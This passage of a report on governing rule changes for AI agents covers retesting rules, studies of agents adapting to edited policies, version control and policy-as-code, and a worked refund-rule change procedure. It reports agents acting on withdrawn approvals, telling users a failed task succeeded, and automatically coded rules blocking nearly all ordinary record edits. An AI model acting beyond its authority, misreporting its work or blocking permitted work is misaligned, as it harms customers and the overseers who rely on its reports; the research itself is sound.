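Rules accumulated in this repository too. When the main rule file reached 3,543 words, Hassanzadeh Aliabadi set a limit on its size, and the text moved into other files. A manual clean-up then cut the total by 32%, but the total grew by 27% within three weeks.

Hassanzadeh Aliabadi advises recording with each rule the model version that made it necessary and a date for retesting it. A change of model is also an obvious time to retest. The team can replay the task that first went wrong, with and without the rule, and archive the rule if it makes no difference. All 30 sessions on Sonnet 5.5 took 10 minutes and cost about $3.55, so a team could afford far more than three runs per rule. The team needs to save the original task when it writes the rule, because a reconstruction may leave out whatever triggered the failure.

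This test suits rules about common, minor mistakes, but it works poorly for rules against rare, serious ones, like wiping unsaved work. In the replay, no run attempted the destructive command, so the test could not show whether the block was still needed. Removing a block that is still needed could destroy data, which is worse than the occasional false alarm from keeping an unnecessary one. Anyone who wants to delete such a rule should therefore have to show that it is no longer needed.

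## Experiments on agents whose rules change

Replaying a task with and without a rule can show whether the rule still has an effect, but not whether an agent that has worked under an old version will adopt a new one. In several experiments from 2026 that bear on this question, the results depend largely on how the agent learns of the change. Recent models mostly apply a clarified rule when they receive its exact wording. They are slow to notice an unannounced change, and they often repeat what worked before if an old version is still in their memory or conversation.

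### When the agent receives the new text

Choi, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *PolicyBank*, tested agents whose written policy differed from what the company wanted. They built on the service tasks of τ-bench, where auditors had found answer keys that contradicted the written rules. Instead of correcting the keys, they treated them as the company's real requirements and wrote a clarification for each gap. The gaps were of three kinds:

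| Kind of gap | Written policy | Clarification |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous scope | Travel insurance gives a full refund for cancellations due to health or weather. | It also covers other legitimate unforeseen circumstances. |
| Missing exception | Customers can exchange an item for a different option of the same product. | A customer with a defective item can have an identical one. |
| False dependency | A customer with a delayed flight can get compensation if they want to change or cancel. | They can get it without changing or cancelling. |

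Each affected task had three "sister tasks": a simpler version, one with a different customer, and one with added distractions. Gemini 3 Pro passed 1% of the airline sister tasks with only the original policy and 90% when the developer supplied the clarification. With the clarification, its chance of passing a task four times in a row was 87%. Its score on the original airline tasks hardly changed (66% before, 68% after), so the clarifications did no visible harm there.

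The 90% figure is more useful than the rise from 1%. Choi and colleagues looked for gaps among tasks that four leading models consistently failed, so the rise is larger than a typical edit would achieve.

PolicyBank itself is a memory system designed to infer the clarification from feedback. After each task, a second model compares the agent's actions with a developer's comments and revises the agent's notes on the rule. The agent passed 74% of the same sister tasks when the developer explained what it should have done, and 31% when the feedback was only a pass or fail mark. The system also overcorrected. After learning that insurance covers more than health and weather, the agent approved a cancellation that didn't qualify, and the notes needed another revision. *ESCROW* (2026), a similar system for company agents, lets a model propose revisions but deploys only versions that have been evaluated.

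Supplying the clarification is close to what a company does when it edits a policy, except that someone had already worked out exactly what the new sentence should be. All the examples in the table let the agent do more for the customer, so they give little evidence about edits that let it do less.

An edit can also conflict with habits the model acquired in training. Barreto, Roesti and Tahaei (2026), in *Alignment Inertia*, asked two small, older models to decide whether a platform should remove or allow 500 medical claims and 500 posts that might be hate speech. The models first decided without a policy. They then decided again with a system prompt that set a more permissive or a stricter policy. The researchers counted only the conflicts, meaning cases where the policy required a different decision from the one the model had made by itself:

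override success rate = conflicts in which the model switches to the policy's decision ÷ all conflicts

When a written policy conflicted with a model's own decision, the model followed the policy in 10.2% to 80.0% of cases. Llama-3.1-8B followed the permissive medical policy in 69.4% of conflicts, but followed the stricter one in only 10.2%, or about 35 of 343 claims. Further training on examples of the new policy lowered the rate in six of eight conditions, although in three of those six the researchers had run short of training examples.

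This only loosely resembles a company editing its agent's rules. The models judged single texts instead of acting over many steps, newer models may be easier to redirect, and the conflict was with the model's training rather than an earlier policy. But a team can easily adapt the formula by using the agent's decisions under the old text as the starting point. Suppose extending a refund window from 24 to 48 hours changes the right answer for 25 of 500 test customers. An agent that ignored the edit would still get 95% of the cases right, but its override success rate would be zero. Running the old version twice would also show how many decisions change by chance.

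A company can also leave the decision to a separate classifier. In *BABELSAFE*, Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026) built one that reads the user's rules along with each text, then names any rule the text breaks and explains why. It scored higher than 11 other classifiers on the paper's own benchmark of safe and unsafe texts, and on average across six existing benchmarks. Those scores measure how well it spots unsafe text, not how well it applies a rule after someone edits it. Since the classifier reads its rules at run time, an edit applies from the next check without retraining. This is much like editing the rules of a content filter, but less like editing an agent's instructions, which the agent has to keep following through a long conversation.

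### When nobody announces the change

Some experiments change the rule without telling the agent. A company that edits a rule document can give the agent the new text, so these experiments are closer to factual drift, in which a department changes its practice and nobody updates the document.

In *AdaExploreBench* (Wang, Lai and colleagues, 2026), a hidden rule determines which of four actions best suits each case in a simulated job. The agent can try out invented cases to learn the rule before it decides the real ones. Partway through, one factor in the rule is replaced by another, and the effect of a third reverses. On a scale where 0 is random guessing and 100 is always choosing the best action, Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 67 and GPT-6 Sol 62. The other six models scored between 8 and 53.

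Removing the hidden change raised scores by an average of only 6.2 points, so most of the difficulty lay in learning the original rule. A company's agent has an easier start because it can read that rule, so the models' scores for identifying what had changed are more relevant. The best model scored 64 out of 100, and five of the eight scored below 30.

Huang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Robust Long-Lived Agents*, followed agents for longer. They built 18 simulated workplaces, such as a cinema booking office and a medical appointments desk, and gave 20 models a series of 16 to 32 tasks in each. The agents saved notes on what they learned. Without notice, the researchers moved resources, changed permissions or altered the conditions for valid actions. They then compared the notes with a private list of what was now true.

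After the first task that a change affected, Gemini 4 Argon had recorded 37.63% of the required updates, the most of any model, compared with 33.27% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 29.37% for GPT-6 Astra. In 487 cases where an agent's notes had been right before the change, the share of new information in the notes rose from 21% after the first affected task to 65% after the fourth. The agents also kept about 90% of the information that was still true, so leaving old text in place was a bigger problem than deleting too much.

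The 37.63% doesn't mean that agents broke the new rule the rest of the time. An agent can find a moved folder and finish the job without correcting its notes, and some evidence of a change appears only in later tasks. GPT-6 Astra also graded all the notes, including its own. Even so, a company that relies on agents to notice a change in its practice should expect some customers to be treated under the old one for a while.

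### When an old version survives

An agent can have access to the current rule and still act on an old one, for example because its notes file or a long conversation is full of earlier cases. In *ScrambleToolBench*, Toh, Majumder and colleagues (2026) counted how often agents fell back on old knowledge. They gave 28 software tools meaningless names, such as "fn_32e7", and the agents had to work out by trial and error which tool each name ran. Between tasks, seven of the names switched to different tools. A stale call is an attempt to use a name for the tool it previously ran.

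| Model | Stale calls per task | With a persistent memory |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.6 27B | 3.67 | 2.05 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.75 | 2.77 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 2.38 | 2.76 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 2.33 | not tested |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0.93 | 0.44 |

Some stale calls are reasonable, because trying the old name is a normal way to find out that it has changed. Each task needs four tools, and on average one of them has just changed names, so a careful agent might make about one stale call per task. A low count isn't always good, since GPT-5.4 Mini averaged 0.02 but gave up before solving any task. Adding a memory clearly helped two of the four models that had one, but made Claude Sonnet 4.5 slightly worse, possibly because the memory kept outdated names. The test is very different from a policy edit, since nobody rewrites any text and the names have no meaning.

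*Experience Rot* (Xu, Yin and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on tools that changed between tasks. An agent first completed a task, such as scheduling a meeting, and then got a similar one after the tool had changed. In one case, the field for participants changed from "attendees" to "guests". The tool's current definition listed "guests", but agents often wrote "attendees" again. The service accepted the request and saved a meeting with no participants, and the agent told the user that the task had succeeded.

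When the documentation didn't explain what a value meant, agents with no experience succeeded 63% of the time. Those with valid experience always succeeded, and those with outdated experience succeeded 23% of the time. Complete documentation was not enough to fix this, and its position made a large difference:

| Added to help an agent with outdated experience | Success with complete documentation |
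|---|---|
| Nothing | 46% |
| A notice that the service has changed, with version numbers on the tools | 50% |
| An instruction in the system prompt to check the documentation | 29% |
| The same instruction next to the user's request | 99% |
| The documentation itself next to the user's request | 99% |
| An instruction to read back the saved result and correct it | 91% |

Reading back the result also helped when the documentation was incomplete, raising success from 23% to 69%, but it more than doubled the number of model calls. Checking the documentation hardly helped in that case, because it didn't contain the answer.

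These experiments changed tool interfaces, and an agent might be less likely to overlook a new prose rule than a renamed field. But when a rule changes mid-conversation, the agent also has a history of successes under the old version, and a payment system may accept a wrong refund as readily as the calendar accepted "attendees". For conversations already in progress, a company would do better to put the new rule next to the customer's latest message than to rely on the system prompt alone.

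Tests of an edit should also include conversations that the agent produced itself. When Xu and colleagues wrote the earlier task by hand and included a step that checked the result, agents with outdated experience succeeded 88% of the time instead of 46%, because they copied the check.

In *When Stale Constraints Go Unchecked*, a study cited by Xu and colleagues, Nakayashiki (2026) gave agents six one-line memories from earlier work. One said that a discount had lost customers and that the company must not use it again. A later record had withdrawn this ban, but the memory still stated it. Before choosing what to do, each agent could look up the sources of two memories. Looking up the ban's source would also return the later record.

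In the first run, 77.3% of decisions followed the withdrawn ban. The agents seldom looked for the correction, but they readily accepted it once they saw it, and all 32 that looked it up unprompted acted on it. In a later experiment, they checked the ban's source in 17.0% of episodes when they could make two checks, and in 88.7% when they could make four. Choosing at random would have given 33% and 67%, so the agents tended to avoid checking the ban's source when they had few checks.

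Nakayashiki also tested two simple remedies. Showing the date of the latest record beside each memory had little effect. Adding one sentence that told agents to prioritize memories stating a limit on something they were considering raised the share of correct decisions by 89 percentage points. This sentence is worth testing in any agent that keeps notes about company rules.

Of these experiments, Nakayashiki's is closest to what happens when a company edits a rule and forgets to update the copies. But it tested only a lifted ban, where the old rule makes the agent too cautious. If the company adds a ban, the old notes contain no limit to check, so the remedy might not work.

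It would be safer to find and correct copies of the old rule in the agent's memory as part of the edit. Searching memory by relevance will still return outdated notes, because an old note about refunds is just as relevant to a refund request as a new one. *PACMI* (2026) tracks which memories depend on one another, so that a change to one triggers a check of the others. It keeps outdated memories as history, which a company may need to explain a past decision. Marking a note as outdated may still not be enough, since *STALE* (2026) found that models can recognise that a memory is outdated and still not apply the new information.

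### Tasks under way when the rule changes

Some tasks will be half finished when an edit to the rules takes effect. The team needs to choose which version those tasks follow. Otherwise the software's defaults will determine it, and some Claude Code sessions would keep the old version.

| Choice | When it fits | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Finish under the old version | The task is short and the old rule does little harm, or a customer has already relied on it. | The agent keeps applying a rule that the company has withdrawn. |
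| Switch to the new version | The task is long and most of the work so far is still valid. | Someone has to decide which earlier steps and approvals still count. |
| Stop and restart | The old rule is dangerous, or the edit undermines most of the work so far. | The agent loses work and may repeat something it has already done, such as paying a refund. |

The best evidence on switching comes from experiments on withdrawn approvals. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects*, gave five models service tasks in which an approval could change before the agent acted on it. When they received no notice of the change, all five usually acted without authority, even when they could have looked it up. A timely notice prevented nearly all such actions by the GPT, Fable and Sonnet models, and fewer by Qwen and Gemma.

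In *Experience Rot*, by contrast, a notice barely helped. It said only that the service had changed and where to read more, so the agent still had to find out what was different. A notice about a rule change should therefore state the new rule and list the pending actions it affects.

Even a good notice can fail, so Santos-Grueiro recommends that the software carrying out an action check that the approval is still valid at that moment. In one test, three models had to publish code after losing permission to do so. All 12 attempts went through without the check, and none did with it. In 11 of the 12 cases with the check, the agents published to a test site for which they had separate permission. The check added less than a millisecond on average. A company could use the same method for a refund limit, but not for a rule about tone.

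An agent can keep some of its earlier work when its rules change. *Authorization Closure Graph* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that records which permissions depend on which parts of an instruction. When the user revises one part, the system cancels only the permissions that depended on it and asks only for what is missing. This improved both safety and task completion rates across three models. The method is harder to apply to a prose policy, because a sentence may affect decisions in ways that nobody recorded.

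Restarting is simpler but wastes work. *Serving a Revisable World* (2026) points out that a system that starts a task again from nothing loses the effort spent on obsolete work and repeats some work that was still useful. Restarting is also dangerous if the agent sent a payment request just before it stopped and doesn't know whether it went through. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) recommends recording the request, its unknown outcome and the permission behind it, so that someone can check what happened before the new run tries again.

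All three choices are harder when agents delegate work, because stopping the main agent may leave its helpers running. *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (2026) requires the system to stop any new delegation when authority is withdrawn and to define what happens to work already in progress.

The right choice can differ between edits to the same sentence. If a company shortens its refund window from 48 hours to 24, it would be fair to honour requests customers have already made. If it discovers the agent has been paying refunds to the wrong accounts, it should stop every running task at once. Whoever approves the edit should make this choice before release. The company should also record the policy version with each refund so it can find the affected customers later.

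## Keeping rules in version control and turning some of them into code

A company can record which version of its refund policy an agent applied only if it keeps the old versions. Software teams use version control to keep old versions of their code, and some organisations now use it for their written policies too. They can also translate the most exact rules into policy-as-code, so that a program applies them whatever the agent decides. But version control doesn't make anyone review an edit, and the code may differ from the written rule.

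### Controlled documents at GitLab

GitLab, which makes software for storing and reviewing code, keeps its staff handbook under version control. GitLab's *Controlled Document Procedure* defines a controlled document as a policy, standard, procedure or guideline that the company maintains for regulatory compliance, customer trust or security. Anyone at GitLab can propose a change to one by opening a merge request, GitLab's name for a pull request. But a code owner, someone listed as responsible for that file, must approve the change before it takes effect.

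Reviewers must also check that the description gives the reason for the change and that someone has scheduled an announcement to staff. GitLab reviews every controlled document at least once a year, even if nobody has proposed an edit. Exceptions need their own approval and have an expiry date.

The version history shows who made each change and why. For example, the entry for Maynard's *Implement improved controlled document handling* has a paragraph of explanation and the identifier 3fb9ff9f, which refers to one exact state of all the files. An agent's log could store such an identifier with every refund.

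For a time, however, GitLab did not enforce its approval rule. GitLab's *MR approvals on Controlled Documents not enforced* reports that the handbook had almost fifty controlled documents, and that any of the project's many maintainers could merge changes to them. Someone had almost merged a change without the owner's approval. Listing the owners in a file was not enough. A repository setting also has to require their approval, according to GitLab's *Add controlled documents to codeowners*. Maynard's change added an automatic check that every controlled document has a listed owner. Without the setting, staff could still skip the owner's review, as someone at xAI did in May 2025.

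The 2015 edition of ISO 9001, the international standard for quality management, has similar requirements for what it calls documented information. An organisation must identify its documents, review and approve them, control changes to them, and make them available where people need them. The standard doesn't prescribe a method, so either a signed paper form or a merge request can satisfy it. It also doesn't require the approver to be someone other than the author.

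### What a comparison of two texts misses

Version-control software can display two versions of a file with the added and deleted lines marked. This shows every changed word in that file, but not what the change does.

For example, GitLab's *Change Management Policy* in 2024 required a change's reviewers and approvers to be people who had not worked on it. By July 2026, GitLab had replaced the policy with a much shorter text that requires approval by "appropriate stakeholders" and refers to a separate standard for details. Comparing the two versions shows that the 2024 requirement is gone from this page, but a reader has to open the standard to find out whether GitLab dropped it or moved it.

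A rule's meaning can also change while its words stay the same. Suppose a refund policy allows cancellation "within 24 hours of booking", and a glossary in another file defines booking as the moment the customer reserves a seat. If someone redefines it as the moment of payment, customers who pay after reserving get extra time to cancel, even though nobody edited the refund policy. Anyone reviewing a change to a definition therefore needs to search for every rule that uses the term.

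People also see changes that aren't there. In *Neurosymbolic Characterization for Reliable Access Control Policy Analysis*, Vatsa, Hall and Eiers (2025) gave 41 people with software backgrounds two versions of an access policy for cloud storage that looked different but allowed the same requests. Only 44% recognised that the new version added no access, and 39% that it removed none. When the participants saw a summary of what each version allowed, the figures rose to 95% and 93%. Everyone did the task without the summary first, but the researchers estimate that practice alone would have raised the scores only to about 70%.

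The opposite mistake is to overlook a real change. Microsoft's *Policy Versioning*, part of a tutorial on governing agents, gives a constructed example. A file of five rules controls which tools an agent may use, and both sending email and transferring money need a person's approval. The legal department wants to block email completely, so someone rewrites the message attached to the email rule. They accidentally rewrite the message on the transfer rule too, and both messages lose the words "requires human approval".

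The example's program searches the message for those words to decide whether to ask a person, so after the edit it refuses every transfer without asking anyone. The comparison lists both edits, but they look like routine tidying.

In the tutorial, running the same five requests through both versions exposes the fault. Two results differ, but the team had listed only the email one as an expected change. Writing that list before the test is important because an author who sees the two differences first may decide that both were intentional.

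The design is also fragile, because the outcome depends on a phrase in a message meant for people. With a separate field set to "escalate", rewording the message wouldn't change the outcome. The edited file also gives a higher priority to the rule that blocks file writing. That made no difference in the test, because priority matters only when this policy conflicts with another one. A team therefore has to test the full set of rules that will run together, even when the rules are code.

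### A refund rule in Cedar

Two common languages for policy-as-code are Rego, which belongs to an open-source program called Open Policy Agent, and Cedar, from Amazon's cloud computing business, AWS. AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies* begins with two requirements in English: only John can process refunds, and the limit is "$500 or less". Without the account details, the Cedar version looks like this:

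```
permit (principal is User, action == Action::"refund", resource)
when { principal.name == "John" && context.amount < 500 };
```

The first line covers who is asking, what they want to do, and to which system. The second sets the conditions. If John asks to refund $450, he meets both conditions and Cedar permits it. If he asks to refund $750, he fails the second condition, and Cedar denies the request because it denies anything that no rule permits. A rule that begins with "forbid" overrides any rule that permits the same request.

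But if John asks to refund exactly $500, the English version allows it and the code doesn't, because "<" means "less than". The mismatch was still in AWS's documentation in April 2026. AWS's explanation below the code also gives the limit as "less than $500", so checking the code against that explanation wouldn't reveal the mismatch.

The policy language also limits which rules a team can turn into code. AWS's *Policy Overview* notes that its service can't compare dates and times. To enforce a 24-hour refund window, a team would need other software to calculate the hours since booking and pass Cedar the number. If the agent supplied the number, the check would depend on the agent reporting it correctly.

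Cedar also judges each request separately. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy, 2026) points out that many violations depend on a sequence of actions. An agent may be allowed to read a customer database and to send email, but reading the database and then sending an email could leak private data.

### Amazon's translation tools

AWS sells two services that turn English into formal rules. One controls an agent's actions and the other checks its answers.

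The service for actions, AgentCore Policy, became generally available on 3 March 2026, according to AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026). A developer describes a rule in plain English, and the service writes candidate Cedar code. The service then checks the code against the definitions of the agent's tools and looks for rules that are too permissive, too restrictive or impossible to satisfy, according to AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore*. Once the team has approved a rule, a gateway outside the agent checks every tool call that passes through it.

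These checks probably wouldn't catch the $500 error, because "less than $500" is a sensible rule. But the service has a log-only mode, which records what a rule would have blocked without blocking it. A team could start a staged release in this mode.

The service now also accepts Dogwood, a newer language for rules about sequences of actions. A Dogwood rule can block a transfer unless an approval came earlier in the same session, or keep a running total under a budget.

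Automated Reasoning checks, the service for answers, extracts variables and logical rules from a document the team uploads, such as an employee handbook. AWS's *What are Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?* describes a "fidelity report" that scores how much of the document the rules cover and how accurately. The report links every rule to the statement it came from, so after an edit the team can find which rules to check again. The team then tests the rules and saves a version that nobody can alter. When the agent answers a question, a model translates the answer into the same variables and the service checks it against the rules. The service only reports problems, so the company's own software has to block or rewrite the answer.

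AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks now include natural language test Q&A generation* (2025) advertises up to 99% accuracy at detecting correct responses. That figure is a best case for checking answers and doesn't show how accurately the service will extract rules from a particular company's handbook. The service can also save work by generating test questions from the uploaded document. Someone who knows the policy should still write some of the tests, because a model that misreads a sentence when extracting a rule may misread it again when writing the question.

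### How Prose2Policy translates a sentence

Gupta and Sreenivasamurthy (2026), in *Prose2Policy (P2P)*, describe each stage of a similar translation and count how many rules get through it. Their tool turns English access rules into Rego in six steps:

1. A model decides whether the text contains an access rule, meaning a statement of who may or may not do what to which resource. It also splits compound sentences, so a sentence that lets nurses read prescriptions but forbids them to change any becomes two rules.
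2. The model extracts six elements from each rule: the decision (allow or deny), the subject, the action, the resource, any condition and any purpose.
3. Software compares these elements with the organisation's list of valid names. If the subject, action or resource is missing, it stops and reports what it needs.
4. The model writes the Rego code, which denies everything that the rule doesn't allow.
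5. Other programs check the code for errors and poor style, and compile it.
6. The tool generates requests that the rule should allow and requests that it should deny, then runs them.

Gupta and Sreenivasamurthy tested the tool on 485 access-control statements from earlier research.

| Stage | Result | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Accepting the statement | 389 of 485 (80.2%) | Whether the tool found a clear access rule |
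| Compiling the code | 371 of 389 (95.3%) | Whether the code is valid Rego |
| Requests to allow | 305 of 371 (82.2%) | Whether the code permits what the extracted elements permit |
| Requests to deny | 367 of 371 (98.9%) | Whether the code refuses what they don't permit |

Of the original statements, 63% produced code that passed the test for allowed requests. The 98.9% score is less impressive than it looks, because code that refused every request would get 100%.

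None of these figures measures whether the code matches the original sentence. The tests come from the same six elements as the code. If the model extracts "doctors" where the sentence has "nurses", both the code and the tests will be wrong, and the tests will still pass. Gupta and Sreenivasamurthy recognise this risk and plan to generate the tests separately.

They attribute most failures on allowed requests to faulty tests rather than faulty code. This has some support, since the pass rate on allowed requests was only 62.1% when fixed rules generated the tests instead of a model. The result therefore depends heavily on how the tool writes its tests.

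### Checking the translation

A better test compares the generated code with an independently prepared reference version. *AutoCedar* (Vatsa, Shome and colleagues, 2026) did this for 200 access policies. When a model translated the requirements directly into Cedar, 66% of its policies were equivalent to the reference, compared with 89% for the AutoCedar system.

AutoCedar determines what each sentence means before writing any code. One of its examples is "The producer may also download any track", in a policy that already lets band members download. The sentence could give the producer separate permission or limit downloads to a band member who is also the producer. The system proposes a reading, translates each condition separately, and shows the translation in plain English beside the source sentence. A reviewer, either a person or another model, approves or rejects it.

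Two policies are equivalent if they give the same answer to every possible request. Cedar has a tool that can prove this for many policies. If two versions differ, it returns a request on which they disagree. For example, if one version has "less than 500" and the other has "500 or less", it would return a request for exactly $500. Nothing comparable exists for prompts, which a team can only test by running the agent on more cases.

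However, the tool compares code with code, so it can't check an English sentence directly. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) offers a partial solution, which is to translate the code back into English. It first divides the policy into numbered requirements. A model given only the finished code for one requirement then describes it, and the system compares this description with the original requirement. This could well have caught AWS's error, because "less than $500" doesn't match "$500 or less".

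The method depends on the model reading code accurately. In a 2025 study by Vatsa and colleagues, the better models described access policies consistently but correctly predicted only 59% to 68% of decisions on individual requests. Newer models probably do better, but a few test requests at the exact limit take little effort to run and don't depend on a model reading the code correctly.

### Rules that need judgement

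Many rules are exact enough to turn into code. In *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety*, Hong, She and colleagues (2026) found that ordinary software could enforce 74% of the requirements in three sets of agent tests, including τ²-bench. Nearly all of those needed only a simple check, such as whether the passenger has already taken the flight that the agent is about to cancel. When the rules were only in the prompt, agents broke enforceable ones in 20% to 78% of tasks. Enforcing the rules in code stopped these violations, and the agents completed at least as many tasks as before. This agrees with the small replay experiment described earlier, in which code checks worked and a written rule didn't.

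The share is probably lower for a typical company policy. Hong and colleagues could analyse only tests with verifiable rules, and 85% of the 80 sets they reviewed had none. Some had only instructions to refuse anything "unsafe", without defining the word.

Translating more rules into code can block ordinary work. Mondl, Maisel and Brock (2026), in *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code*, automatically translated an 88-rule policy for an agent that handles medical records. The automatic version covered more rules than the 23 that Hong and colleagues had coded by hand. But on recordings of ordinary tasks by an agent that already had the hand-written checks, the automatic version blocked 85 of the 86 runs in which the agent tried to change a record.

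Mondl and colleagues count these as violations that the 23 checks missed. Two of the rules that blocked most often required the agent to restate the patient's identity and get confirmation before each change. Because the checks were applied to recordings, the agent couldn't respond to a refusal by asking for confirmation. But a hospital that enforced these rules without giving the agent a way to get confirmation would stop almost all of the agent's useful work. Mondl and colleagues warn that developers respond to overly strict rules by turning off the protection.

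Other rules can't be stated exactly enough for a program to enforce. *From Alignment to Access Control* (Baracaldo, 2026) contrasts a list of forbidden words, which a program can enforce, with "prevent hateful speech", which requires a model's judgement. When a company simply asks the model to obey, the paper calls this "Pretty Please" enforcement. Imperfect enforcement is the best available for a rule against flattery, but it's a poor choice for protecting a database, because access controls can do that reliably.

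IBM has developed a format between prose and code. In *Granite. Trust Policy Tools*, Baracaldo, Mello and colleagues (2026) put each rule in a file with fixed fields for the risk, the type of reply, and what a reply may and may not contain. The limits are written in ordinary language. In their example, a user asks a tourist app how a minor can buy beer. Where alcohol is legal for adults, the rule requires an explicit refusal and bans advice on getting around age checks, but allows the app to state the legal drinking age. Where alcohol is prohibited, a different file requires the app to steer the user politely to another topic.

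The fixed fields make it easier to compare two policies and generate test questions from them. Enforcement is still inexact because a model has to judge whether a reply "normalizes" underage drinking.

IBM also tested the format with the people who would have to use it. Five staff members, including lawyers and engineers, discussed 102 draft rules, and a sixth, with real authority in the company, decided which to approve. They merged duplicates and reduced the set to 80. In a separate trial, three legal experts wrote a new policy without difficulty, but copied the files into Word to edit them and track changes. When this happens, someone needs to bring the edited text back into version control, or the agent may use a different version from the one the lawyers approved.

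### Which version should be authoritative

Once a rule exists in both English and code, the two versions can conflict, either because the translation was wrong or because someone later edited only one of them. The company then has to decide which version counts.

The argument for the code is that it determines what happens, gives the same answer every time, and lets a team prove what a change to it does. Vatsa, Hall and Eiers take this view of access policies. In their system, people rely on a description derived mathematically from the formal policy and use a model's simpler summary only as a reading aid. A team that agreed would edit the code first and generate the English from it.

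The argument for treating the English version as authoritative is that managers approved it, customers relied on it, and staff who understand refunds can check it. Code enforces a mistake as consistently as it enforces a correct rule, and a mathematical proof doesn't help if the translation from English is wrong. *LeanGuard* (2026), which proves that an agent's actions comply with a formal policy, offers guarantees only "relative to the formal specification and trusted inputs". It could prove that refusing every $500 refund complies with the formal policy, even though customers are entitled to those refunds. If the code were authoritative, a programmer's slip would become company policy without anyone approving it.

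Code can also leave out something that readers of the English rule would assume. AWS gives the example of a student who says, "I can submit my homework late because I have a fake doctor's note". A person reading the school's policy would know that a fake note doesn't count, but AWS's checks might accept the claim if the formal rules have no variable for whether a note is genuine.

The English version should therefore be authoritative for any rule that affects customers or needs approval from someone outside the engineering team. For purely technical permissions, such as which program may read which folder, it may be better to keep only the code, because nobody relies on an English version and a second version could stop matching the code.

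When a rule is needed in both English and code, people should edit the English and derive the code from it. AutoCedar, which is built for this, keeps a log of approved interpretations, each linked to its source sentence. When a requirement changes, the reviewer rechecks only the affected entries, and the system generates new code from the log.

A team without such a system can keep both versions in one repository and have software reject any change to one version unless it also updates the other or explains why no update is needed. The agent's prompt may contain a third copy of the rule. If the prompt still gives the refund limit as $1,000 after the limit in the code has changed to $500, the agent will promise refunds it can't pay.

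Someone will still find a disagreement in live use. Until a person settles it, the software should choose the outcome that is easiest to reverse. For John's $500 refund, that means holding the request for a manager instead of paying or refusing it.

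## One rule edit taken through a full change procedure

Holding refunds for a supervisor's approval works only if the agent recognises which ones need it, and a small edit to the rule can make that less clear. In this invented example, an online shop has an agent that handles 2,000 refund requests a week, about 100 of them for more than $200. Its system prompt contains the rule "Refunds over $200 require a supervisor's approval". An employee proposes to shorten this to "Large refunds require approval".

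The shop takes the edit through nine steps, each with at least a loose counterpart in the American process-safety standard:

| Step | Closest clause in the standard |
|---|---|
| Request | (l)(2)(i) and (iv): the basis for the change and how long it will last |
| Classification | (b) and (l)(1): whether it is a replacement in kind |
| Impact review | (l)(2)(ii) and (iii): effects on safety and on operating procedures |
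| Testing | (j)(4): dated records of equipment tests, with the tester's name and the results |
| Authorisation | (l)(2)(v) and (l)(3): approval, and informing the people affected |
| Staged release | (i)(2): a safety review before start-up |
| Monitoring | (f)(3) and (m): yearly certification of procedures, and investigation of incidents |
| Closure | (l)(4) and (5): updating the plant's documents |
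| Rollback | (f)(1)(i)(D): written conditions for an emergency shutdown, and who carries it out |

OSHA doesn't require plants to introduce a change in stages. But a shop can easily run two versions of a prompt side by side, which a plant can rarely do with an old reactor and its replacement.

### Request and classification

The request gives the old text, the new text, the reason and the expected effect. The employee's reason is sensible. The $200 limit appears in five places in the prompt, and someone had to edit all five the last time the shop changed it. If the rules referred to "large refunds", the number would need to appear only once.

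The employee expects the agent to treat every customer as before, so any real change in behaviour will count as a fault. If the aim had been to reduce approvals, the same test results might have looked like a success. The expected effect therefore has to be recorded before the tests.

Next, someone classifies the edit. AWS's *AGENTOPS07-BP03 Augment change management to accommodate technical improvements and business requirements* recommends looking at both the technical scope of a change and its impact on the business. A reworded prompt with no business impact can pass quickly, while a new tool that affects legal compliance needs a full review. The shop has four routes:

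| Route | Edits it covers | Who approves | Tests | Time limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | Typing errors, and rewording that leaves numbers, deadlines, roles, exceptions and permissions alone | One colleague who knows the rule | Regression set, run several times | Decision the same day |
| Major | Anything that changes one of those items or could affect payments | The manager responsible for the rule and an engineer, neither of whom wrote the edit | Regression set, cases near any limit, new cases, staged release | Decision within two working days of the test results |
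| Emergency | Edits to stop harm that is already happening | A competent person on duty | A check that the text has loaded and the fault has stopped | Full review begins within 48 hours |
| Temporary | Edits for a limited period, such as a postal strike | As for a minor or major edit, depending on content | The same, plus a test of the text that will return | Software restores the old text on a set date |

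The edit takes the major route because it removes a number and a named role, even though it shortens the rule by only three words and the employee regards it as tidying. Software can detect most such removals by comparing the two texts, which is safer than asking authors to rate their own edits. A minor edit also moves to the major route if the tests show more differences between the old and new versions than between two runs of the old version.

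An emergency edit may only restore an approved version or make the agent more cautious. A cautious edit that sends every refund to a supervisor would create a queue of 2,000 a week, but the shop can clear a queue more easily than it can recover money paid to the wrong people. The 48 hours come from OSHA's deadline for starting an incident investigation.

### Impact review

A supervisor who approves refunds and an engineer who knows the agent compare the two texts. They notice that the new one sets no dollar amount for "large". The agent might judge a refund's size by the price of the order, the customer's earlier refunds, or a customer's remark that $400 is nothing to a company like this one. The new text also no longer requires "approval" to come from a supervisor, so the agent could accept the customer's own confirmation.

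There is some evidence that vagueness makes agents less consistent. Yagubyan (2026), in *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, gave six models 19 tasks and ran each task ten times. Clear tasks averaged 0.72 and ambiguous ones 0.52, on a scale where 1 means two runs filled in the details of their tool calls identically. The ambiguous tasks were vague requests, such as help preparing for tomorrow's meetings. The result supports the reviewers' worry, but the models are now old and the study doesn't show how much the word "large" would matter.

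The reviewers then list everything else that depends on the rule: the payment software, the prompt for the backup model, the staff handbook, and the help page that tells customers how long a refund takes. They could reject the edit at this point, but they send it for testing because the employee's aim is reasonable and the results will show what a better version has to fix.

### Comparing the versions on past cases

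The team picks 400 past refund requests at random and replays them in a copy of the system that can't pay anyone. For each request, it records whether the agent paid, asked for approval, refused, or asked the customer a question. Comparing the text of the replies would be no use, because in Yagubyan's experiment fewer than 5% of final replies matched exactly across repeated runs.

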